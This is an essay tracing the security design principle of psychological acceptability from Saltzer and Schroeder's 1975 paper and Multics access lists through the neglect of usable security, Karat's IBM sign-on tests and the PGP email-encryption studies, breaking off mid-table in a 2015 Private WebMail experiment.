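# Psychological acceptability and usable security: from Multics to passkeys and the oversight of AI agents

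## The principle as first stated, and the terms needed to follow it

Psychological acceptability is the principle in computer security design that a protection mechanism, such as a password check or a list of who may open a file, must be easy to use and must match the way users think about protection, so that they apply it routinely and correctly. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), stated it under that name in 1975. Usable security is the research field that now studies how people use security mechanisms and how to design mechanisms they can use.

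*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) is about computers that many people share. One of its examples is an airline reservation system. A reservation agent is allowed to book and cancel seats for passengers whose names he can supply, but the airline might not want him to print the full passenger list, because it wants the right level of management to review any police request for it. The computer can enforce this division of authority only after someone has described it to the computer, and psychological acceptability concerns that person.

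The principle takes up three sentences of the paper and contains two claims. The first, about effort, is that designers must make the human interface easy to use, so that people "routinely and automatically apply the protection mechanisms correctly". The second, about understanding, is that the better the mechanism matches a user's image of what he wants to protect, the fewer mistakes he will make. If he has to translate that image into a "radically different specification language", he will make errors.

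Researchers now call such an image a mental model, meaning a user's picture of how a system works and what it protects. Saltzer and Schroeder also use the phrase near the end of the paper. For example, a person can easily drag a document to the wastebasket on the screen but wrongly believe that the document no longer exists. On most computers it stays there until somebody empties the wastebasket, and a stranger who buys the machine second-hand may be able to read it.

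As the wastebasket shows, a mechanism can satisfy one claim and fail the other. Typing forty names onto a list, one file at a time, may fit the user's picture of protection, but he will still stop doing it after a week. A single switch takes no effort, but if he misunderstands its effect, he will set it wrongly every time. A designer can fix the tedious list by removing work, but fixing the switch requires a different concept behind it. Later summaries of the principle tend to lose this distinction. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* reduces the principle mainly to the requirement that the interface reflect the user's mental model, and others reduce it to ease of use.

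Psychological acceptability is the last of eight principles in the paper. The other seven are economy of mechanism (keep the design small and simple), fail-safe defaults (refuse access unless a rule grants it), complete mediation (check every access to every object), open design (do not rely on keeping the design secret), separation of privilege (require two keys where feasible), least privilege (give each program and user only the privileges the job needs), and least common mechanism (minimize the machinery that users share). Nobody at the time knew how to build a large system without flaws, and Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as lessons of experience, not laws, that reduce the number and seriousness of flaws. A design that violates one of them should be reviewed carefully, and the designer may then conclude that the violation does not matter. Saltzer and Schroeder ran no experiments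 on users, so both claims about human behaviour rest on their judgment from building and operating such systems.

Much of that experience came from Multics, a time-sharing system, meaning a large computer that many people use at once from separate terminals. MIT, Bell Telephone Laboratories and General Electric began the project in 1965, and the last site running Multics shut it down in 2000, according to the Multicians' *Multics timeline 1965-2014*, a history by people who worked on the system. Saltzer had described the system's security in a 1974 paper, *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics*. Four of the eight principles, including psychological acceptability, are revised from text in that paper.

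The 1974 version called for an interface designed for "naturalness, ease of use, and simplicity", so that users would apply the protection mechanisms routinely and automatically. The 1975 revision added the word "correctly". A user who sets permissions on every new file, yet each time leaves read access open to a project he left last year, meets the 1974 standard but not the 1975 one. Counting how many people use a mechanism is therefore not enough to show whether it is acceptable in the later sense. That also requires finding out whether they got the protection they intended.

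### The common access list in Multics

The best early illustration of the matching claim is the Multics access control list, which belonged to one file and named the people who could use it and how each could use it. Multics identified people by personal name and project, as with Jones of the Budget project, the example in Multicians' *Multics Data Security*. One entry might allow Jones to read a file but not change it. The owner could also write a single entry for everyone on Budget by putting a special character in place of the personal name. When a program running for Jones tried to open the file, the system searched the list for an entry that covered him and checked its permissions.

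Saltzer and Schroeder valued two properties of such lists. An owner can learn who may open a file by reading its list, provided he also knows who may change the list, and he can withdraw access by removing a name.

An early version of Multics weakened both properties for convenience. In addition to the list on each file, every directory (folder) had a common access control list, which let an owner control access to all of its files in one place. The system treated the common list as if it came at the end of each file's own list. Suppose the system reads down the combined list and stops at the first entry that matches the user. The owner of a directory with three files adds an entry to the common list that allows Jones to read and write, then deletes it a month later.

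| File | Entry for Jones on the file's own list | Jones's access after the owner adds the common line | Jones's access after the owner deletes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft budget | None | Read and write | None |
| Meeting notes | Read | Read | Read |
| Salary table | No access | No access | No access |

The new line gave Jones full use of the draft budget and changed nothing on the other two files. The deletion is more dangerous, because an owner who thinks of the common list as "the list for this directory" will believe that he has shut Jones out, while Jones can still read the meeting notes. To predict the effect of one change, the owner would have to check the list on every file, which is the work the common list was supposed to save him. Saltzer reported in 1974 that users did make mistakes with the common list.

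The developers had by then removed it. *Modifications to Access Control* (Voydock and Feiertag, 1972), an internal Multics memorandum, gave three reasons. Files in one directory usually do not need similar access, so the directory was the wrong unit for a shared rule. The effect of changing the common list was unclear for any particular file, because it depended on that file's own list. And the rules for the common list became unworkable when combined with rings, the nested levels of privilege at which Multics ran its programs.

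They replaced the common list with an initial list. Each directory now held two sets of default entries, one for new files and one for new directories. When a user created a file, the system copied the default entries into the file's own list and then added any entries the user had specified. An owner could then read each file's complete list in one place, without combining two lists in his head. Changes to the defaults did not reach existing files, but an owner could still change many files at once with a command that edited the lists of all files whose names fitted a pattern. Outside Multics, the Trusted UNIX Working Group recommended the same solution, a default list for each directory that new subdirectories would inherit.

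The memorandum contains other repairs of the same kind. Multics users had no direct way to protect a file against accidental deletion. The system refused to delete a file that its user could not write to, so users removed their own write permission. Voydock and Feiertag noted that, oddly, this protected finished programs, which nobody needs to write to, but left data files exposed. They introduced a "safety switch" that only blocked deletion, which was what users had wanted.

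The developers also fixed how the service programs for backups and printing got access to files. These programs had used a special list that users could neither see nor override, so no owner could determine who had access to his files. The developers moved the programs onto the ordinary access lists. So that users wouldn't have to learn about backup programs to have their files backed up, the system automatically added the necessary entry to each new file's list. The few owners who wanted special protection could remove it.

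All this evidence is modest, because neither the memorandum nor Saltzer's paper counts how many users made mistakes, or how much less often they made them afterwards. The argument from the structure of the common list is strong even without such a count, because it shows that a user could not know the effect of his own change from what he saw.

Saltzer also thought the repairs did not go far enough, and in 1974 he named the complexity of the user interface as the second serious weakness of Multics protection. He proposed studying how users describe to themselves the protection they want, then building interfaces that let them express it more directly. A year later, Saltzer and Schroeder extended the complaint to most systems, writing that the interfaces were so intricate that users had trouble working out how to state their needs and verifying that they had asked for the right thing. They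 made this remark while discussing how to certify that a protection system is correct, next to the proposal to prove mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. It belongs there because even a perfect proof does not help a user who has specified the wrong protection.

The 1975 paper also considers mechanisms that rely on human judgment while the system is running. A prescript is a rule that somebody must follow before access is permitted. For example, the system might delay a change to an access list for a day, or hold it until a second person attempted the same change or a designated person gave a signal, as with a court order. Such rules were meant to place some independent check on powerful users. A modern permission prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse one action by a program, works in a similar way. Saltzer had already pointed out a problem with such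 arrangements in 1974. If users must bring every change to an administrator and he becomes a bottleneck, they learn to go around him.

### Authentication, phishing and key pairs

An access list that names Jones is useful only if the system can tell whether the person at the terminal is Jones. Authentication is the verification of a person's identity. Most commonly, the user types a name and a password that presumably nobody else knows, and the system compares the password with its records. Authorization determines what Jones may do once the system has verified his identity.

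Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that a password identifies the user to the computer but gives him no evidence that he is connected to the right computer. They described an attack that exploits this gap. An intruder intercepts the line between a terminal and the computer and connects the terminal to his own machine, which he has programmed to "masquerade" as the real system until the user types his password. The machine then shows an ordinary-looking error message and ends the session, and the user may never learn that the intruder has his password.

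Phishing, or tricking a person into giving a password or other secret to an impostor, exploits the same gap without tapping a line. In a typical case, a customer gets an email that appears to come from his bank, with a link to a copy of the bank's sign-in page. He follows the link and types his password, which the criminal who built the page then uses at the real bank. The customer did what he does every day at the genuine site, where he has practiced typing his password but not checking who receives it.

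The defence that Saltzer and Schroeder described, and credited to Horst Feistel, avoids sending the secret. The user and the computer each hold a copy of the same secret key, a long string of digits that the user might carry on a magnetic card. The user types his name, the computer looks up his key, and both sides use their copies to scramble their messages. If the keys match, the two sides can complete a short standard exchange, but if an impostor is at either end, both see gibberish and know at once that something is wrong. An eavesdropper could still record a session and replay it later, so each message should include something that changes every time, such as the date and time.

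Because both sides hold the same secret, they need a safe way to share it beforehand, and a thief who copies the computer's table of keys can impersonate every user. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way to separate the two roles of the key. A key pair consists of a public key, which its owner may give to anyone, and a private key, which the owner keeps secret. To send Ana a confidential message, Ben encrypts it with her public key, and only her private key can decrypt it, so they never have to meet to agree on a secret.

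The pair also makes digital signatures possible. A digital signature is a string of digits that Ana computes from a message and her private key, and that anyone can check with her public key. If Ana signs an instruction to pay Ben 100 dollars, her bank can check that the signature matches the instruction. If Ben changes the amount to 1,000 dollars, the signature no longer matches, and he cannot make a new one without Ana's private key. Signing can also replace a password. A website sends a random number it has never used before, Ana's device signs the number, and the site checks the signature against the public key it has on file. Her private key never leaves the device, and a thief who steals the site's records gets only public keys, which do not let him sign in.

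The check shows that a signature matches a certain public key, but it cannot show that the key belongs to Ana. An impostor can create a key pair in a minute and publish the public key under her name. Some person or mechanism has to connect keys with people, and if ordinary users must do this, both claims of psychological acceptability apply to the task.

### Hit rates, false alarms and base rates

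Many protection mechanisms, such as a mail filter or a person deciding whether to let a program proceed, sort the harmless from the dangerous. Two numbers describe how well such a check performs. The hit rate is the share of real dangers that it catches, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Neither number means much alone, because a guard who stops everyone has a hit rate and a false alarm rate of 100 percent, and one who lets everyone through has a rate of zero on both.

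What a user experiences depends on a third number, the base rate, which is how common real danger is among all the cases checked. Imagine a mail filter with a hit rate of 90 percent and a false alarm rate of 1 percent, and a company that receives 100,000 messages, of which 100 are phishing attempts. The base rate is then 0.1 percent. The filter flags 90 of the 100 phishing messages. It also flags 1 percent of the 99,900 harmless ones, which comes to 999. An employee who investigates all 1,089 flags will find that about one in twelve is real. In general,

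share of flags that are real = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ (hit rate × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate)).

At a company under heavy attack, where 10,000 of the 100,000 messages are phishing attempts, the same filter catches 9,000 of them and raises 900 false alarms, so 91 percent of its flags are real. The filter is no better than before, but the higher base rate changes what employees learn from experience. At the first company, they learn that a flag usually means nothing.

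The formula also shows how accurate a check must be when danger is rare. If the hit rate stays at 90 percent, the first company's false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 percent to about 0.09 percent, or roughly one harmless message in 1,100, for half of the flags to be real. A designer who tests the filter on a sample that is half phishing will not notice this problem, because nearly 99 percent of the flags will be real even at the original false alarm rate.

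## Why the principle was neglected from 1975 to the mid-1990s

In 1996 Mary Ellen Zurko and Richard Simon, researchers at the Open Group Research Institute, looked for published studies that applied usability testing to secure systems and found two since 1985. They observed in *User-Centered Security* that least privilege and fail-safe defaults had become standards in the security literature, while very little work had followed on psychological acceptability. Later histories of the field are much the same, and people often shorten the account to the claim that everyone ignored the principle for twenty years.

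That claim is too strong. Payne and Edwards (2008), in *A Brief Introduction to Usable Security*, trace attempts at easier sign-in back to 1982, when Sigmund Porter proposed passphrases, sequences of words that are longer than a password but easier to remember. In 1984 James Haskett suggested that users memorize a rule instead of a password. If the rule is to move each letter forward by one, the user answers the prompt BEL with CFM. Zurko and Simon themselves credit Privacy-Enhanced Mail, an email encryption project begun in 1985, as the first security application with an explicit user-centered philosophy, because its stated goal was to add to what users could do instead of restricting them.

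There was much less work outside passwords and email, and at least one good idea failed to spread. Multics had kept default access settings for each directory since the early 1970s. But Unix let a user set the default for a whole session, so someone who worked on public files in the morning and private ones in the afternoon had to remember to change it in between. Zurko and Simon, who took the example from a 1988 textbook by Morrie Gasser, thought the user was unlikely to remember.

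### What the Orange Book rewarded

The US Defense Department issued its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, usually called the Orange Book, in August 1983 and reissued it as a standard in December 1985. According to the foreword (Department of Defense, 1985), its purpose was to provide technical criteria for hardware, firmware and software, and methods for evaluating them.

The criteria sorted systems into classes, from D (lowest) to A1 (highest). A system in class C2 had to identify each user and record what that user did. From B1 upward, it also had to label files with their classification and restrict access according to those labels. Class A1 required a formal specification of the design and a mathematical argument that the design satisfied the security policy. An evaluator could check all of this from documents, code and tests, without watching anyone use the system.

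According to Richard Smith's review of the eight principles (Smith 2012), most of them made it into the Orange Book. Psychological acceptability had only a slight influence on it. Higher classes required a trusted path, which assured users that they were typing their passwords into the real system and so countered the impostor attack that Saltzer and Schroeder had described. The criteria also required a user's guide to the security features, and the National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Writing the Security Features User's Guide for Trusted Systems* advised vendors on writing one. But apparently no class required evidence that people who had read the vendor's guide could protect their files. Even a perfect manual would not have fixed the common access list in Multics, and a vendor who repaired such a design would not have earned a higher rating for it.

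### Karat's tests at IBM

The better documented of the two studies that Zurko and Simon found shows what the evaluators were missing. In 1989 Clare-Marie Karat worked on a new sign-on procedure for a mainframe application that 23,000 IBM branch-office employees used about a dozen times a day. The old procedure made employees identify themselves again for every transaction, give a password, select an application and type a short command code. They needed 30 to 40 of these codes on average, and some needed almost 60, but IBM told them not to write any down.

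*Usability Design and Evaluation for Privacy and Security Solutions*, by Karat, Brodie and Karat, gives her first-hand account. The developers had already designed the new screens and begun coding, and they expected users to sign on in about eight seconds. Karat got them to agree on a measurable objective, that 95 percent of users would complete the sign-on without error within the first three attempts. She then ran three tests, changing the design after each of the first two.

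| Test | Participants | Error-free sign-on | Typical time, first to third trial | Would install it unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper screens, in branch offices | 5 | 20 percent | Over 3 minutes to 48 seconds | None |
| Revised paper screens, in a laboratory | 10 | 90 percent, after seven attempts | About 80 to 20 seconds | 60 percent |
| Working code, in a laboratory | 12 | 100 percent, after three attempts | 24 to 7 seconds | 100 percent |

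The repairs were ordinary. Karat made the screens clearer and rewrote the error messages so that users could recover from mistakes. The project architect replaced a confusing choice of navigation paths with a single path. After signing on, employees saw only the types of transaction they were authorized to make, so the restrictions remained but employees no longer had to work around them.

Four of the five people who tested the first design failed, which is enough to show that it was bad. All twelve people who tested the last design succeeded, but this is weaker evidence that it was good. If the true success rate had been 78 percent, a group of twelve would have produced a perfect score about one time in twenty, and about 5,000 of the 23,000 employees would have had trouble on the Monday after installation. Karat reports that support calls and user surveys after the release showed no such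 trouble. She also calculated that the usability work returned two dollars for each dollar spent, counting only the first three sign-ons, and ten dollars with later savings included. Karat worked on the project herself, and her figures concern ease of use and productivity. She did not measure whether the new procedure was harder to attack.

### Which explanations have evidence

The best-documented explanation is that security researchers judged systems by proof and inspection. The Orange Book required formal verification for its highest class. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula's security model, the first to win wide attention, translated military classification levels into mathematics. Zurko and Simon complain that researchers then spent much effort trying to apply it to every kind of system. One result was "label float", the tendency of information to drift into higher classifications than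 it needs. For example, a system might mark an officer's lunch schedule secret because the officer had a secret file open while writing it, and a proof would still confirm that the system had followed its rules.

This preference for proof lasted into the 2000s. The *HCI & Security Systems Workshop Summary*, from a 2003 meeting, records that security people like mathematical proofs and that the study of users offers none. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (De Paula, Ding and colleagues, 2005) still describes mathematical guarantees as the fundamental concern of security researchers. This evidence shows that the field valued proof, but nobody has shown that researchers would have studied users if they had valued it less.

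There is also decent evidence that the study of human-computer interaction developed separately from security research. Both studies that Zurko and Simon found appeared in the proceedings of the Human Factors Society's 1989 meeting, where few security researchers would have looked, and much of the other work they cite appeared in human-computer interaction publications. The two groups also started from different views of the user. In *Security and the User*, the introduction to a 1999 panel, Treese calls it an axiom of security that users are the weakest link. In slides for the same panel, Zurko quoted Karat's "bill of rights" for users, which holds that if someone has a problem using a system, the problem is the system.

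A third explanation is that the early users were trained staff. Zurko and Simon trace most research on secure systems to the military, which selects and trains people to follow procedures, however onerous. Karat and colleagues likewise write that designers of security products had a highly trained technical user in mind. Neither work tests the idea, and Karat's results count against part of it. Only one of her first five participants could sign on without error, although they came from a workforce with college degrees, good computer skills and an average of five years at IBM. In the other 1989 study, William Mosteller and James Ballas logged the error messages that users of a secure system received and found that the pattern of errors did not change as users gained experience.

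Training did not prevent the mistakes, though it may have spared designers the consequences. An employer can order a clerk to keep using a bad system. By 1999, as Treese pointed out, people were shopping and banking online, and nobody could enforce a security policy on them because they were not employees. The revival of interest in the mid-1990s fits this explanation, but the timing is almost the only evidence for it.

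Least privilege may have become standard while psychological acceptability was neglected because an engineer can remove a privilege alone, but has to watch people use a mechanism to find out whether they understand it. The lack of a test is the weakest explanation. Saltzer and Schroeder gave designers no test of whether a system was psychologically acceptable, but they gave none for least privilege either. Applying least privilege strictly requires knowing which privileges a task needs, and Zurko and Simon note that systems supporting it rarely define where a task begins and ends. By 1989, Karat had also written a good one-sentence test for ease of use.

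### User-centered security

Zurko and Simon proposed the name "user-centered security" for models, mechanisms, systems and software that have "usability as a primary motivation or goal". They rejected the belief that security and ease of use inherently conflict. Karat had met her objective with the same methods that worked for other products, and they took this as a sign that secure applications are no harder to improve than others.

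Zurko and Simon described three ways to proceed. Designers could run usability tests on secure systems, as Karat had. They could add security to products that people already found usable, such as groupware, which lets people work together on shared material. Or they could derive the security model from what users need, the approach Zurko and Simon expected to yield the most.

They had already tried the last approach in MAP, a six-month prototype that controlled access to documents on a web server. They wrote that access control lists are "the assembly language of security policy", complex and low-level, and that only an expert could hope to get one right the first time. MAP let people write rules closer to the way an organization states its policy. For example, an administrator could label a folder "Budget" and a subfolder "Managers", then add a rule that readers must belong to every group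 named in a document's labels. A member of the Budget group could then read documents in the main folder, but needed to be in Managers as well to read those in the subfolder.

The prototype ran into the same problem as the common access list, which Multics had dropped 24 years earlier. Labels and rules applied to whole branches of the directory tree, branches could overlap, and a reader had to satisfy every rule that covered a document. Zurko and Simon admitted that it was hard to tell which rules applied to a given document, and that nobody could easily make an exception for one document inside a branch. They concluded that protection should depend on a document's type rather than its location, and that the interface must show the combined effect of all the rules. They report no trials with users, so their paper is better evidence of the problem than of their solution. They left the question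 of whether people find rules easier than lists to a successor project, Adage.

### The field gets organized

Two papers in 1999 drew much more attention to the subject. In one, Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar reported an experiment with the encryption program PGP, and in the other, Anne Adams and Angela Sasse studied passwords at work. In 2003 researchers in human-computer interaction held their first formal workshop on security, and the Computing Research Association named user-centered security a grand challenge. Another workshop followed at Rutgers University in 2004. These meetings led to the annual Symposium on Usable Privacy and Security (SOUPS), which began in 2005 and had doubled its attendance by its sixth year. Also in 2005, Lorrie Cranor and Simson Garfinkel published *Security and Usability*, the field's first large reference book, which includes Karat's account of her IBM work.

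Zurko's 2005 essay, also titled *User-Centered Security*, described the subject as close to becoming an established branch of both parent fields. She asked why so much ground had been lost since 1975 and sorted the obstacles into three groups: human and social, technical, and related to product deployment. She wrote that even the most basic tools of one discipline were hard to apply in the other. This is true of laboratory testing, for example, because, as Karat and colleagues point out, security is rarely what a user set out to do. A tester who asks someone to "sign on securely" makes security the main task, and the participant may take care that he would never take at work. Participants at a 2009 workshop in Washington still complained of inconsistent terminology, too little data, and researchers who did not know each other's work.

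### Later versions of the principle

In the Cranor and Garfinkel book, the computer scientist Matt Bishop interpreted the principle strictly. Ideally, a security mechanism should make a task no harder than it would be without the mechanism, and in practice it should add as little difficulty as possible. He noted that difficulty depends on the user, since a programmer may easily set file permissions that a secretary cannot. Bishop argued that developers rarely apply the principle, and that when they do, they often design for their own mental models. He did not support this with a study, but the IBM project is a good example. Its developers were confident in their first design, and an expert who tried the second version completed each task in six seconds, while ordinary participants needed 20 seconds even on their third trial.

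Bishop also counted system administrators as users. In one of his examples, a site runs a secure, nonstandard mail server. Two commands install all the latest patches, but whenever these include the standard mail server, the administrator has to remember to reinstall the secure one. This arrangement is unacceptable even for an expert administrator, because the site's protection depends on someone remembering an extra step.

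Saltzer returned to the principle in a 2009 textbook with Frans Kaashoek, where, as Smith reports, it became "least astonishment". Smith considers this much clearer because it replaces a benefit that is hard to describe with a problem that is easy to recognize. It also seems less demanding. Smith says that passwords fail the 1975 principle but might pass the new one, because users find them bothersome but no longer surprising. On that reading, least astonishment keeps the claim about understanding but loses much of the claim about effort, which Bishop's version puts first.

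In 2012, Smith wrote that psychological acceptability is "honored more in breach than observance". He listed it with economy of mechanism and complete mediation as the three principles that no longer had a central role in practice. He thought it carried more weight than it once had, although cost often overrode it. He left it out of the eight principles in his own textbook, each of which had to reflect current practice and not merely be nice to have. That requirement is hard for a neglected principle to meet, and Smith later suggested that he might have included least astonishment. He also found that the graphical tools of 2012 for setting file permissions still required sophisticated knowledge of the existing settings to tell how a change would affect a particular user's access.

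## Email encryption from PGP to automatic encryption

PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) is a program that encrypts and signs email using key pairs. The makers of version 5.0 (1997) advertised a new graphical interface that would let novices use cryptography. Suppose Ana wants to email Ben her medical results, and neither has used PGP before.

Before Ana can send Ben an encrypted message, Ben has to create a key pair and choose a pass phrase to protect the private key. If he loses the private key and has no backup, nobody can ever read the messages encrypted for him. He then publishes his public key, usually on a key server, a public database where anyone can post a key under any name. Nobody can remove an entry, so a key he made while experimenting stays there permanently.

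Ana now has to work out that she needs Ben's public key, not her own, and find it on the server. She should also check that the key is Ben's. To sign the message, she needs her own key pair, and Ben needs her public key to verify the signature. Finally, she encrypts the message with Ben's public key, signs it with her private key and sends it. If she forgets to encrypt it, the results go out in readable form and she cannot recall them.

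### Whitten and Tygar's study of PGP 5.0

In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, Whitten and Tygar (1999) asked whether an average email user could complete these steps in a few hours without making a dangerous mistake. They chose PGP 5.0 because its interface seemed good by consumer software standards. They reasoned that if people still failed with it, those standards were not enough for security.

Whitten and Tygar's 1999 paper "Why Johnny Can't Encrypt" defined security software as usable if the people expected to use it reliably learn which security tasks they need to perform, can figure out how to perform them, don't make dangerous errors, and are comfortable enough with the interface to keep using it. Most of this restates Saltzer and Schroeder's claims about effort and understanding, but the requirement that people learn of the task is new. A Multics user who opened an access list already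 knew he had protection to set, but someone writing an email may not realize they need to encrypt it.

Whitten and Tygar also described five properties that make security hard to design for. One is the unmotivated user property, which means that people sit down to send email, not to manage security, so they put off learning about it or assume that it works. The abstraction property is that security often depends on abstract rules about who may do what, and most people other than programmers never write such rules. The lack of feedback property is that software can hardly warn a user that his settings are wrong, because only he knows what he wanted. The barn door property takes its name from the proverb about locking the barn after the horse has gone. Once a secret has been exposed, even briefly, its owner can never be sure that nobody read it. The weakest link property is that an attacker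 needs to find only one mistake, so a user cannot learn security by trial and error as he would a spreadsheet.

Before testing anyone, Whitten and Tygar did a cognitive walkthrough of the program, in which experts go through a task step by step and try to imagine what a novice would think at each point. The padlock and key icons might mislead a novice into assuming that he could always decrypt what he had encrypted, because an ordinary key both locks and unlocks. The quill pen icon for signing didn't show that signing uses the private key. One button both decrypted a message and verified its signature, but its icon showed only decryption.

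Other flaws could cause users to lose their data. Users could download a deleted public key again but could never recover a private key without a backup, yet the program showed the same confirmation question before deleting either. It also reminded users to back up their keys somewhere other than the main hard drive, but the default location was its own folder on that drive.

Based on the walkthrough, Whitten and Tygar also recommended hiding PGP's "validity" and "trust" ratings from beginners. A key's validity rating showed how sure the user was that it belonged to the person named, and its trust rating showed how far the user relied on its owner to vouch for other keys. Whitten and Tygar thought most users worried about eavesdroppers rather than false keys and would trust every key they acquired anyway. Hiding the ratings would have made the program easier to learn, but it would have given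 beginners even less reason to ask whether a key was genuine.

Twelve experienced email users aged 20 to 49 then tried the program. None could describe the difference between public and private key cryptography. Each played the coordinator of a political campaign who had to send the candidate's itinerary to five team members in a signed and encrypted email. They had 90 minutes, the manuals and a short lesson in the email program. The experimenter played the team members, answering emails and telling participants when a message had arrived unencrypted or nobody could decrypt it.

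| Task | Participants who managed it |
|---|---|
| Publish their own public key | 10 of 12 |
| Get the team members' public keys | 8 of 12 |
| Express concern about whether to trust those keys | 3 of those 8 |
| Send the team a correctly signed and encrypted message | 4 of 12 |
| Decrypt a reply | 4 of the 5 who received one |

Three of the twelve participants sent the secret itinerary unencrypted. Two noticed immediately, but the third seemed to believe the program had encrypted it for him. Eleven participants figured out how to encrypt with some key, but seven of them used only their own public key, so the team could not read their messages. Another participant created a key pair for each team member and none for himself. Three people hesitated to publish their public key because the program showed both keys as a single icon, and they feared they would publish the private key too.

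With only twelve participants, the results are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 10 to 65 percent. The participants were also using the program for the first time, so the results don't show how well practiced users would do. The emailed hints made the results look better, since two of the four who succeeded did so only after fairly explicit prompting. Whitten and Tygar accepted this because hints could hide a problem but not create one. The most damaging result is that three of the twelve participants exposed the secret, even though they had no other work to do and knew they had to protect it.

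### Was the interface to blame, or the handling of keys?

Whitten and Tygar concluded that ordinary interface design cannot make security usable for people who do not already understand it, and that designers would need to reduce the security model to its essentials and find better ways to teach it. Their evidence about the limits of ordinary design is weaker than their evidence that PGP 5.0 was hard to use. They tested only one program, and several of its flaws were ordinary. For example, PGP displayed the word "encoding" when it was encrypting a file, and Whitten and Tygar themselves wrote that usability testing should have caught this. Karat had fixed IBM's sign-on procedure by testing, revising and retesting it. Whitten and Tygar did not try that with PGP, so they showed that an attractive interface is not enough, but not that standard methods fail.

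Garfinkel (2005), in *Design Principles and Patterns for Computer Systems*, gave a different explanation. Every secure email system based on public keys had failed in the marketplace, so the flaws of PGP 5.0 might explain that program's failure but not the others. All these systems required the recipient to create a key, get it to the sender and convince the sender that it was genuine before the sender could encrypt a message. Garfinkel called this the "Public Key Deadlock".

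The standard way to establish who owned a public key was through a certificate authority, an organization that checks a person's identity and signs a certificate linking it to the key. S/MIME, an email encryption standard that used these certificates, was already built into common programs such as Microsoft Outlook, but users had trouble obtaining a certificate. Garfinkel proposed key continuity management, which does without the authority. When Ben sets up his email address, his program creates a key pair, and it then sends the public key with every signed message. Ana's program stores the key for each address and warns her if a key changes.

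The scheme cannot expose an impostor who writes to Ana before Ben does, because her program has no earlier key to compare. But once the program has stored Ben's key, it can check whether today's message comes from the same person as last month's. Garfinkel compared the scheme with no certification at all, which was what most people had, and did not claim that it was better than certification in theory.

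He and Robert Miller tested the idea in 2005 with 43 people, reusing the campaign scenario and adding an attacker who tried to obtain the candidate's schedule. Participants used Outlook Express, which had buttons for signing and encrypting. A prototype called CoPilot drew a colored border around each message: yellow for a new key, green for a familiar one, red for an address whose key had changed, and gray for no signature. Fourteen people saw only gray borders, 14 saw the colors without an explanation, and 15 saw the colors after a 50-second briefing on what they meant. The table gives the percentage who tried to send the attacker the schedule.

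| Attacker's message | Gray borders only | Colors | Colors and briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar address, changed key | 71 | 64 | 13 |
| New address, new key | 79 | 50 | 60 |
| Familiar address, no signature | 75 | 58 | 43 |

The colors did little to protect people from an attacker using a changed key unless a briefing explained them. The briefing said that the sender had likely either moved to a different computer or was an impostor, and only two of the 15 people who received it fell for the attack. The colors and briefing made no statistically significant difference when the attacker wrote from a new address. Many participants wondered whether the message really came from Sarah on the campaign team, but accepted the explanation that she was working from home. Only two noticed that the address misspelled her name.

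Other participants devised their own check by emailing a question to the sender's campaign address, but some mistook the attacker's next message for the answer. Even in the briefed group, only a third resisted every attack. Garfinkel acknowledged that the briefing might have made people watch for an attack, and he added this group only after the experiment had started. Office workers who first encountered an impostor two years after the same briefing would probably do worse.

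Participants had little trouble with the legitimate requests for the schedule, and nearly all complied. This favors Garfinkel's explanation, but the results are not directly comparable with those from 1999. He had changed both the email program and the handling of keys. CoPilot also could not yet create certificates, so he made them himself and set them up beforehand.

Automatic keys did not ensure that people encrypted their messages. Encrypting now took one click, and the instructions said to keep messages secret from everyone outside the team, but only ten of the 43 participants always clicked the button. The deadlock cannot explain this, because the participants already had the keys, but Whitten and Tygar's idea of the unmotivated user can. Each explanation therefore seems right about a different part of the task. Automation can remove the work of exchanging keys, but if encryption is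 optional, the interface still has to remind people to encrypt.

### Sixteen years later

In September 2015 Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues at Brigham Young University tested Mailvelope, a browser extension that adds PGP to webmail services such as Gmail, for their paper *Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt* (2015). They asked students to come with a friend, put the two in separate rooms and gave them a scenario about filing taxes. One had to use Mailvelope to send the other a Social Security number and other sensitive details, and the recipient had to reply with an encrypted confirmation code. The pair could search the internet and contact each other however they liked.

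Nine of the ten pairs failed in the 30 to 45 minutes available. In two pairs, the sender never managed to send anything with Mailvelope. In two others, the recipient received a block of scrambled text and did not realize that he had to install Mailvelope himself. The most common mistake, made by seven pairs, was encrypting a message with the sender's own public key, which users had also done in 1999. One student exported his private key and emailed it to his friend with the password, which let the friend read the message but also let in anyone else who obtained the email. One participant said that outside the study, "After five minutes, I would have just given up and called."

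The successful pair needed the full 45 minutes and was the only pair in which someone had already learned about public-key cryptography. The study had no older participants and no security professionals, but its young, educated Gmail users should have found a browser extension easier than most people would. Mailvelope looked nothing like PGP 5.0, but users still had to create and exchange keys. The result supports Garfinkel's view that a better interface around the same procedure would not be enough. It does not rule out the remedies that Ruoti and colleagues proposed, such as built-in tutorials and automatic invitations to recipients who have no key, because the program they tested included none of them.

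### Should encryption be invisible?

An earlier PGP test suggests that security should not disappear from view entirely, even if people cannot manage keys. In *Why Johnny Still Can't Encrypt*, Sheng and colleagues (2006) studied PGP 9, which encrypted mail in the background. While users were writing a message, the screen didn't show whether it would be encrypted. A notice appeared after an encrypted message was sent, but nothing appeared after an unencrypted one. Users didn't notice the background program and kept clicking the S/MIME buttons that came with Outlook Express. None of the six participants managed to encrypt a message.

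Private WebMail, another encryption tool for Gmail, handled keys automatically. One study compared it with a separate desktop program in which people encrypted text by hand and pasted the result into an email. People who encrypted by hand made fewer mistakes and understood the system better. But the two programs differed in many ways, so it was unclear whether the manual step was responsible. A later experiment separated the effects of automating encryption from those of hiding it.

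For *Helping Johnny Understand and Avoid Mistakes*, Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues (2015) built two versions of Private WebMail that differed in one step. In the automatic version, a user who had turned on encryption for a message clicked "Send encrypted". In the manual version, the user clicked "Encrypt", saw the text turn into scrambled characters, and then clicked "Send". Fifty-one people, mostly students, each used one version for tasks such as emailing bank details to a new employer.

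| Measure | Automatic (27 people) | Manual (24 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average usability score, out of 100 | 79.1 | 81.1 |
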